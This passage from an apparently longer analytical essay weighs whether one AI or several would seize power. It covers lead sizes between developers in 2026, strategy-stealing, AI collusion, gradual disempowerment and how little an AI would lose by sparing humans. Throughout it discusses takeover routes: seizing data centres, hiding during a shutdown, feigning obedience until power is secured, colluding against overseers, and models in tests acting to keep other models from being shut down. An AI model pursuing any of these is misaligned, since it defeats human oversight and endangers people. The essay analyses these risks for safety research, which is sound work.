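Takeoff could be gradual because improvements become harder to find. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* suggests that growth might be exponential at first and logarithmic later, so the leader would slow down while others are still growing exponentially. A longer takeoff also gives rivals more time to make breakthroughs.

Takahashi expects delay because an AI whose design is already efficient needs better hardware to become much more capable without using more resources. Developing hardware that relies on new physical effects requires experiments, and an experiment takes as long as the process it studies. Simulation often doesn't help, because a simulation detailed enough to reveal something new about matter usually runs more slowly than the matter itself. This is a good argument against a takeoff that lasts an afternoon, but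 a fast takeoff is still possible if the AI's design is inefficient, because the AI could improve a great deal on the chips it already has.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But faster progress doesn't always mean a bigger lead. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing reasoning model, R1, within months of the first one.

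Rivals can also copy or steal a leader's advantage, which is no longer decisive once everyone has it. AI researchers around the world draw on much the same published science, and leaks can reveal which approach a leader has taken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived. According to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, American companies already suspect Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

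Defenders of Bostrom's argument can reply that a thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. If capability doubles every month and the thief needs two months to put the stolen model to use, the leader will by then be four times as capable as the stolen copy. Theft is therefore a good way to catch up with the leader in a gradual takeoff, but a poor one in a fast takeoff. A stolen superintelligence might also not help the thief, because a misaligned copy could side with the original.

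Rivals can be weaker than the leader, however, as long as they are strong enough to avoid being overruled. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that reaching that strength usually takes less time than achieving domination. Some rivals might develop in secret, so that the leader wouldn't know whom to disable. How many could do so depends partly on the hardware required. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has at least 64 specialised chips. That is too many for a hobbyist but affordable for thousands of companies and most governments. Training a new frontier model takes far more chips and would be much harder to hide.

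### Turning capability into control

An AI could have the best ideas and still lack the means to carry them out. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and several governments understood the implications, but nobody tested an atomic bomb until July 1945. Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt about superintelligence: even the most brilliant ideas require procurement and production before they change anything.

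Some military advantages may be out of reach for any attacker, however intelligent. Analysts worry that a state with a superintelligence could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, either by finding and destroying its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that let nothing through. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. One possible reason is that submarines are easier to hide than to find.

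Takahashi uses a strict definition of a decisive strategic advantage: having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. To be sure of having them, an AI would need to predict its rivals and its surroundings faster than the rivals could react, which he thinks would take orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else has. Perhaps no state in history has had a decisive advantage by this definition, yet some have conquered their neighbours. European colonisers couldn't counter every possible move by the peoples they defeated, who lacked ships and guns like theirs. An AI willing to risk failure could take over with a much smaller advantage than Takahashi requires.

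Takahashi also describes how a modest lead could become permanent. He assumes that imbalances of power normally even out, because technology spreads and rivals catch up. But if an AI gains a large advantage by luck and uses it to take control before the others recover, the result may be irreversible, which he describes with the borrowed term "frozen accident". For instance, an AI with a lead of just three weeks could take over most of the world's data centres in that time, leaving its rivals without the means to catch up.

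That example also weakens the objection about production. An AI that built its own factories would need months or years of procurement, but one that broke into existing computers, or persuaded people to run things for it, could use what others had already built. A lead is therefore decisive if the leading AI can use it to take control before its rivals catch up. A six-month lead would be enough if taking control took three weeks, but not if it took two years and the rivals kept improving.

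Energy use is a weaker obstacle to one AI's dominance. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* estimates that the Go program AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts in 2016, against about 20 for its human opponent, and suggests that such high consumption would slow a leading AI down. But that figure describes one early design, and rivals would have to pay for electricity too. By Takahashi's numbers, modern chips use a few thousand times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so large savings are physically possible.

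### Whether a very large agent would hold together

The Palladium essay argues against the idea of a singleton, stating flatly that "taking over the world is fatal". It claims that even an AI that defeated every rival would break up into rivals of its own.

It first argues that an agent running a planet needs specialised parts, and that those parts will want different things in practice even if they agree on ultimate values. Armies, industries and intelligence agencies in the same country, for example, compete for money and influence. An AI might also be unsure whether to base its economy on something like conventional industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. To find out, it might have to build both on a large scale, and the two would then compete for space and resources.

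Growth also changes the world that an agent's values were meant for. Palladium's example is liberty, which seemed clear to eighteenth-century Americans but has since become much harder to apply. A superintelligence would transform its surroundings far faster, and its parts might reinterpret their shared goal in different ways.

The Palladium essay also argues that an AI that wanted to be certain of staying unified would need to prove that its copies and successors would keep cooperating. MIRI spent years looking for designs that would allow such proofs, without success. The essay connects this failure with results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem, which limit what formal systems can prove and what programs can compute about systems like themselves.

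These results rule out complete certainty, but an AI could stay unified without it. Companies and armies hold together for decades without proof that their members will stay loyal. Unlike them, an AI can copy a trusted part exactly, inspect its code and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. Human institutions provide fair evidence that large organisations tend to become divided over time, but little evidence about an organisation whose members all began as the same mind.

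Distance would make it somewhat harder for a single AI to coordinate its parts. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. For an AI that thinks ten thousand times faster than a human, as in MIRI's picture, that is like about eleven minutes of human thought. Takahashi adds that when connections fail, distributed computer systems can't guarantee both perfect agreement and constant availability, so distant parts of an AI would sometimes have to act before they had agreed. But he accepts that a system can often avoid this by waiting. Empires once governed provinces from which letters took months to arrive, and many of those empires lasted for centuries, although some lost those provinces.

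Timing is the larger problem for Palladium's argument. The essay holds that minds and states are most united when they act against outside resistance, and that they fragment once it is gone. A misaligned AI would face such resistance for as long as humans or other AIs could still fight back, so by the essay's own reasoning it would stay united during the takeover and fragment afterwards. This might shorten a singleton's reign without preventing the conquest, and Palladium allows that the resulting future may be "incompatible with natural humanity".

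### What counts as one actor

Katja Grace pointed out that obedient copies of one model are not a single actor if they have different owners. If a million copies work for a hundred rival companies, the companies are the actors.

Whether misaligned copies of an AI would act as one depends on their goals. Copies that all want the same state of the world, such as the greatest possible number of counted sand grains, have no reason to fight each other. Each could help any other against its employer, and they might need little communication, because each could predict the others' actions by asking what it would do in their place. For the purposes of a takeover, they would be one actor. But if each copy wants something for itself, such as to keep running or to receive a high score, their interests would conflict, much as identical twins can fight over an inheritance.

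Different experiences could also make copies of an AI diverge. A copy that had spent a year defending a bank's network might have different habits and information from one that had spent the year designing drugs. Palladium mentions that an AI's data centres in the eastern and western United States could end up in an armed disagreement. Shared weights make it more likely, but not certain, that copies would still act on one plan when their local interests differed.

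A harder case is two AIs that begin with different goals, divide the world's resources between them and agree never to fight. If the bargain lasts only because each is strong enough to punish the other, there are still two actors, and a change in their relative strength could start a war. If they jointly build a third system that enforces the terms and that neither can override, the world has become a singleton. Palladium similarly allows for a group of agents that combine into one "super-agent" through very precise diplomacy. From outside, the truce and the merger might look the same until one of the AIs tried to leave.

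Several evenly matched AIs could form a singleton by agreement. This case matters for Bostrom's argument because it requires neither a fast takeoff nor a decisive advantage for any one of them. Objections about lead size and imitation don't apply to it, though the objection about coherence does.

A state that commands obedient AI is also a single actor, provided its government can make decisions and have them obeyed. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, and that if the superintelligence escaped control, it might be at the top itself. The first outcome could be a singleton without a takeover by misaligned AI. Some of the human reasons for restraint would apply again, since people would make the decisions. But a ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient machines wouldn't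 have to worry about mutiny, which has stopped many rulers.

It could be hard to tell whether the AI was really obedient. An AI that planned to seize power later might follow every order until its government had defeated all the others. An observer would have mistaken the state for the single dominant actor throughout.

### The gaps between developers at the end of 2026

Most evidence about the size of actual leads comes from comparing open and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available closed model first matching each open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out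 in November. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag has not steadily grown or shrunk across earlier releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI gives an average lag of three months on its own index of capabilities.

These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, Kimi's real lag in December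 would have been about six months, unless Moonshot had also been holding back a better model.

The gap between the leading closed developers matters more to whether a singleton emerges, because the leader's nearest rival may keep its weights private. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored several of these developers' models working inside coding tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led with 80, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 77 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 with 76. Three companies were therefore within four points of each other, though a coding test is weak evidence of who would win a conflict.

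Evidence from inside one of these companies is less reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising. It thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which suggests that better methods could still improve models a good deal on existing hardware.

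METR's calculation included models that the public has never used. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Comparisons of public models omit such models, and thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public ones could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

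Those who doubt that one AI will dominate can point out that the lag in months has stayed in the same range while progress has accelerated. They can also cite an Indian Express report that Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's overall pace only doubled. The estimate came from interviews and informal polls, so it deserves little trust. But if it is even roughly right, something other than researchers' working speed is holding progress back. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it said it was not confident about this.

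People who expect a singleton can accept the same lag and draw the opposite conclusion. If the pace of progress doubles, the doubling time halves, and a constant lag in months squares the ratio between leader and follower. Mozilla's gap of 1.74 times would then become about three times. The lag could also grow if a company whose AI does much of its research speeds up before its rivals do.

It isn't clear that one AI has begun to pull ahead of the others. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates a 1.9-times acceleration in progress for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. That could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the others. METR offered two other possible explanations. Earlier measurements may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or the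 company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals could close part of the gap with Anthropic as soon as they learned what it knows, which supports the view that leads are fragile. But Anthropic kept the information out of the report, so a leader can evidently protect at least some of its methods for a while.

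The measured gaps are all far smaller than the larger numbers in the table. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. At the recent rate, a lag of 93 days means the leader can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower can. For the same lag to make the leader 64 times as capable, capability would have to double roughly every two weeks.

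## What changes if several powerful AIs exist at once

If the gaps between developers stay this small, the first superintelligence will soon have rivals of similar ability. Many people find that reassuring, since Bostrom's argument ends with one AI that nobody can oppose. How much safer several AIs would be, if at all, depends on whether any of them work for people and on what they all do to the planet while they compete.

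### AIs that defend people

The hopeful argument is that several AIs would check one another's power, as people and institutions do now. An AI that tried to break into a power grid would have to get past the AIs guarding it, and one that ordered parts for weapons would have to fool the AIs auditing the suppliers. People could also switch to a rival if an AI treated them badly, which, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), would limit how much each AI could take from them.

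*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) states this hope more precisely, as the assumption that aligned AIs can copy whatever works for misaligned ones. The name comes from games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same winning strategy. Similarly, if a rogue AI gains influence by building robots, the AIs on the human side can build robots too. Shares of power would then stay roughly the same, so a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources would end up with about 1% of the influence over the future.

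Having several powerful AIs helps only if developers have already aligned most of them, which MIRI doesn't expect. Even then, a rogue AI may increase its share of resources by reinvesting more than people do. Suppose it reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while people spend part of their income on living well and their side grows by 5%. If the rogue AI starts with 1% of all resources, it would have about 9% after 50 years.

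A surprise attack is harder for defenders to copy. If the rogue AI's best plan is to release a pathogen without warning, the defenders can strike first only if they know that the rogue exists and where it is. They also can't threaten it with the same weapon, because a pathogen can't infect an AI.

People may also have more to lose, and a small game from the debate over Christiano's post shows how this could decide the outcome between equally strong sides. Player A values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

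B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it can expect from passing. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes and 1.8 if it presses, so it surrenders and gets 2. B wins without a fight because ruin is worse for A than for B. Strategy-stealing works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain, but both sides can lose in a war that could destroy the Earth.

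An international shutdown meant to stop a rogue AI could also switch off the AIs that might be able to fight it. This happened in a scenario exercise held in Washington, D.C., in about 2025, which followed *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so openly that they agreed to shut down AI internationally and unplug the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and rebuild its power. They judged the outcome themselves, so the exercise is better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

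Leaving the defenders running is also risky. AIs that only follow simple orders, such as to shoot a particular robot, might lose to an AI that plans the whole war at machine speed. To win, people might have to let their own AIs run the war, and then keep building stronger ones in case another rogue was hiding. If those AIs were less loyal than they seemed, people would have lost control to their own defenders. Christiano thinks loyal AIs could, at worst, preserve people digitally until the fighting was over. Under Redwood Research's definition, those people would count as survivors only if they had agreed to this.

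Even rare failures matter a great deal if one rogue AI can do so much damage. Suppose a million superintelligent systems are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. People who rely on a balance of power therefore need defenders that can beat a rogue AI.

### Whether AIs would side with each other

The defending AIs might also join the rogue one. If enough AIs cooperated against humanity, they could win without any of them being superintelligent. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. On one set of assumptions about these computing requirements, the chips that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more chips and multiply. A balance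 of power between the companies that owned the copies wouldn't protect anyone if the copies preferred cooperating with each other to being ruled by humans.

AIs with unrelated goals could also have a reason to cooperate. Suppose two AIs each expect a 20% chance of ending up in charge if they leave humans in control for now, because humans will probably detect them and switch them off. If they attack together, they have a 90% chance of winning, and they agree to toss a coin afterwards to decide which of them takes charge. Each then has a 45% chance of ending up in charge.

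People might instead offer either AI a good deal for betraying the other. The standard reply is that superintelligences could predict each other well enough to cooperate, while people couldn't tell whether an AI meant to keep its promise. This seems plausible for systems far beyond human ability, but nobody has shown that it holds for all such systems.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as the AIs involved become more numerous, more varied and more adversarial, as auditors are toward the firms they audit. If twenty AIs are plotting and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does is 64%, but if all twenty are copies that think alike, it could be as low as 5%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on developers choosing varied systems, although buying many copies of the best model is usually easier.

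*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports growing evidence that AI agents can learn to collude, and says we lack a systematic understanding of how to adapt human safeguards against collusion to AI. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes tests of seven frontier models in which models, without being told to, acted to keep other models from being shut down. This behaviour is a reason not to assume that one AI will report another, though it doesn't show that the models felt any loyalty.

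People who expect strong AIs to collude often accept that weaker ones might not. They ask how people could use the weaker AIs in ways that would still protect them when stronger ones arrive six months later. One possible answer is to use the weaker AIs, while they are still reliable, to find security flaws and build up physical defences.

If AIs did rule together, people might live under them for some time before being killed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an illustrative story in which two AI systems declare themselves the new government. A large minority of people accept them, and the AIs' side wins a world war that kills a large part of humanity. The survivors lead pleasant lives until the AIs have built enough robots to run the economy without them. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, including the people, for materials and fuel. All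 of this could happen in the story without one AI defeating the other.

### Peace between the powerful

Game theory gives a reason to expect less fighting than these stories suggest. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over the Earth, and a war would destroy 20% of what they want. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each can expect 40% on average from war. Any division that gives each more than 40% is better for both than war.

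Animals reach similar arrangements. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. Humans could probably exterminate many kinds of jellyfish, but we avoid them instead. Some people infer that even a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. They argue that greater ability makes it easier to avoid people as well as to kill them, so ability alone shouldn't make killing more likely.

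However, a settlement protects only those who could do serious damage in a fight. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. This helped them avoid fighting each other, but no African ruler took part. AIs could similarly make peace with each other and divide up the land that people live on. Even AIs that ignored people could harm them, as people have harmed many rainforest species by clearing land.

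Even a bargain that includes people might leave them worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a tenth of the world's resources to live as well as they did before. An AI that doesn't need or care about people will give up that tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of what it could produce if the talks failed. People who could destroy a fixed number of data centres might be able to threaten a loss that large at first, but not once the AI's output had grown enough. The model doesn't show that anyone would die, because people can survive on much less than they need to live as well as before.

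A bargain can also fail because one side is getting stronger. An AI that expects to be much more powerful next year can't easily convince people that it will still keep today's terms, so people may prefer to act while they can. Mohseni cites the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who thinks such problems are unusually likely between humans and AI, but also Barnett, who argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them.

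*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, the only equilibrium is one in which people try to shut it down and it fights back. Fear of being shut down makes fighting more attractive to the AI, so people's suspicion can cause the conflict they expect. But the game gives each side only two options, and real governments would have many others, such as limiting an AI's access to weapons while leaving it running.

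### Racing for land and energy

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster hardly changes how much a whole society can eventually obtain, but it could give one AI a much larger share at its rivals' expense. An AI at war might therefore take farmland or overheat the planet even if it would prefer to leave people alone.

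Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and each can choose whether to wait that month. If either goes ahead, people die. The AIs later divide everything in proportion to the size of their industries, so one that waits while the other goes ahead ends up with half as much as its rival. The table shows the first AI's share for each pair of choices.

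| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First AI waits | 50%, people live | 33%, people die |
| First AI goes ahead | 67%, people die | 50%, people die |

Now suppose each AI values human survival as much as 1% of all resources. If its rival waits, going ahead is worth 67 to it and waiting is worth 51. If its rival goes ahead, people die anyway, and going ahead is worth 50 while waiting is worth 33. So both AIs go ahead, although both would prefer that both wait. An AI would do better by waiting only if it valued human survival at more than a sixth of all resources and trusted its rival to wait.

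An AI that ruled alone could spare people even if its concern for them was far too weak to affect what it did in a race with other AIs. The same delay would take up one month of a future that might last billions of years. A billion years contain twelve billion months, so an AI that valued people at 1% of its resources would readily wait. It would still need some reason to spare people, though, and nobody could stop it if it had none.

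The size of this effect depends on how fast the AIs grow. If their industry doubled once a year, an AI that went ahead alone would gain only about 1.4 percentage points. A deal that let each AI check that the other was waiting could also save people. If the AIs set up a common authority to enforce the deal, they would have formed a singleton by agreement, and it would have some of the freedom to be generous that a sole ruler has.

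Soares replied that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks one AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage and end such fights quickly. The cause of human deaths that Christiano considers most likely therefore matters most in a scenario that Soares considers less likely.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose their power to AIs that never fight or plot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. Workers earn about 60% of American national income, so companies have customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Once AIs do people's work better and more cheaply, these institutions can keep going without people.

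Competition makes it hard to avoid handing decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in command may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on the labour market, but they depend instead on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. All this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions.

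Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if a person's income grew by 5% a year while demand from AI companies pushed up the price of land by 20% a year, after twenty years that income would buy only about 7% as much land as before. Supply chains that only humans need might also shut down.

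AIs could also remove a cultural safeguard. An ideology that killed its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do, but AIs could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues say this process could plausibly lead to extinction, but that is the least certain part of their argument. Feeding everyone would take a very small share of a hugely productive economy's output, and even a weak government might manage it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long halt in AI progress, or a public revolt while governments still relied on human soldiers, could change the outcome.

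### A model of humans and AI evolving together

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how competition between AIs would affect people if no AI planned anything. In their model, AI systems that share the same policy form a lineage. Each system either spends all its earnings on copying itself or spends a fraction c of them on providing a service to people. The lineages that multiply fastest become the most common.

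Helping people doesn't by itself help a lineage to spread. If one lineage runs a health service that keeps people well, and they build more data centres, every lineage can benefit, but only that lineage has spent resources on the service. People therefore have to reward the helpful systems specifically. In the basic version of the model, they do this by choosing which systems to restore after a disaster, such as a fault in shared weights that stops a whole lineage at once.

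Let p be the chance of a disaster in each training cycle and s the accuracy with which people favour helpful systems over selfish ones. Let h be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The share of helpful behaviour that competition favours is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1),

with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above one as one.

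Suppose disasters have a 2% chance of happening and helping costs 10% of a system's earnings. If people choose perfectly and the AIs can't restore themselves, f is 0.2. At 95% accuracy, f falls to about 0.15, or to about 0.04 if the AIs can also restore themselves a tenth as well as people can. Once that ability reaches about a fifth of people's, competition favours no helpful behaviour, however well people choose.

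Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow and selfish activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can increase without limit, humans survive only if f exceeds one half. A lineage of AIs could therefore keep helping people while the human population died out.

The outlook depends heavily on whether AIs can recover from disasters without human help. In one version of the model, they can't, and people become less able to restore them as the human population shrinks. People never die out in this version, because disasters do more damage to the AIs when people are scarce, which gives people a chance to recover. If the AIs can recover and multiply alone, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of disasters from the same starting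 point, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one pair of runs, people survived when five disasters struck in the first generation but died out when only one did, because the AIs then grew too fast.

People might also stop rewarding helpful systems, because checking which AIs are helpful takes effort and those who leave the checking to others may get the same benefits. Punishing selfish systems more severely doesn't completely solve the problem, since some honest ones will be punished by mistake. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a penalty that removes 30% of a selfish system's copies favours real compliance, while a 90% penalty favours systems that only appear to comply.

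Lo and Zhao present their results as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts. The model assumes that selfish AI activity reduces the human population, so it can't explain how people would die. It also leaves out planning. A superintelligence might help people only as long as it needed them, and its good record would then be weak evidence of what it would do later.

### Extinction without a singleton

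Most of MIRI's argument doesn't depend on how many AIs there are. An AI can have unintended goals and a use for more resources whether or not it has rivals. But the premise about seizing power changes, because no single AI has to defeat everyone else. Several could defeat humanity together, or each could take part of the world from people who could no longer stop any of them.

The reasons for killing people also change. The AI Soares describes kills people partly because they might build a rival, but an AI that already has five rivals gains less from preventing a sixth. But people who run one AI's factories could become targets for the others, as munitions workers have been in human wars.

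Survival also depends on how many of the AIs care about people. The Earth stays habitable only if every AI that could ruin it holds back, so one indifferent AI could kill everyone outside a shelter. But a single AI that cares could keep some people alive in a shelter if it were strong enough to defend them.

Suppose there are five such AIs, and each has an even chance of caring slightly about people. If the chances are independent, all five will care about 3% of the time, and at least one will care about 97% of the time. AIs trained by similar methods on similar text would probably be more alike than independence implies, which would bring both figures closer to 50%. Several AIs could therefore make it more likely that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but less likely that every human dies.

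## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough to save them

Paul Christiano's main objection to Soares is that an AI would need to care about people only very slightly to spare them. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. An AI that valued human survival at more than that would have a reason to spare people.

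Christiano equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with $100 a year, which is about right, since the world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. Shared among eight billion people, $100 is roughly a millionth of a cent each. A billionth of humanity's resources would be about $100,000 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than a trillionth for many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. These sums are small, but that doesn't show that an AI would be as generous with its resources as people are.

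### The price of sparing people

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, thinks nearly all of what an AI would give up by keeping humans alive comes from delay. An AI that had secured its power could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them before expanding again. It would lose far less by later giving people a whole star than by pausing. Greenblatt thinks the pause would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year.

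Waiting costs an AI the distant galaxies that pass out of reach in the meantime. A spacecraft that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a delay of t years loses a share of

3t / 16,000,000,000.

A month's delay therefore reduces what the AI could ever reach by about one part in 64 billion, and a year's delay reduces it by about one part in five billion. Both losses are well below a billionth, as Greenblatt estimates.

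How much the AI would give up depends on what it preserves. It would give up the most by preserving the Earth as it is, because it would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt thinks this would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one, which would lose it under a billionth of its resources. It would lose less by keeping people in shelters while the oceans boil. Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies might use about a trillionth of its resources, which by the formula above equals a delay of about two days.

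It is uncertain how much an AI would save by storing people as digital copies instead of keeping their bodies alive. It would have to gather people for scanning just as it would for shelter, and Greenblatt has guessed that keeping bodies alive might take anywhere from the same resources as copies to a thousand times as many. Still, an AI willing to devote only a trillionth of its resources to people might choose copies, while one willing to devote a billionth could let them keep their bodies. Soares thinks most people would regard it as death if their bodies were destroyed and a backup was stored.

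All these estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humans assume that it has no serious rivals. In a race between AIs, a month's delay can mean losing a large share of the world to a rival.

### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy. Developers train AIs on a great deal of writing by and about people, then reward them for behaviour that people like. He thinks this could easily leave an AI with many minor preferences, including some about the civilisation that built it. Suppose an AI has a thousand independent minor preferences, and each has a 0.2% chance of favouring the survival of the people who already exist. The chance that at least one does is about 86%. Preferences with a common origin would not be independent, though, so the true chance could be much lower.

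Christiano also points to humans, the only highly intelligent minds we have observed. They care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can't threaten them. He thinks humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on this, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

One reply is that human kindness may be a fluke. Yudkowsky has listed many features of our history that could have produced it, such as our ancestors trading favours, living near relatives and using empathy to predict each other. AIs have a different history, so if we reason from our own case, we might be treating kindness as a likely outcome only because it happened to us.

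Christiano answers that we don't ask about kindness just because humans happen to have it. Any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it. He also thinks Yudkowsky's long list of causes of human kindness weakens the case that it was a fluke. If ten unrelated things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have some causes of kindness of their own. For instance, AIs learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. This is a good argument against putting the chance of slight concern near zero, but a single example of a kind species is a poor basis for a more exact estimate.

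Christiano accepts one difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often lowered the AI's score, enough training would remove it. Christiano doubts that kindness is a handicap in ordinary training, but it could become one if companies trained their AIs mainly to win, for example by rewarding them for driving simulated competitors out of business.

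The human record is also less encouraging when animals are useful to us. People protect some animals, but they spend far more on raising and killing others for food. Factory farming shows that slight kindness gives little protection against a stronger conflicting preference. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which concerns only harm that gains the AI almost nothing.

### Caring in the right way

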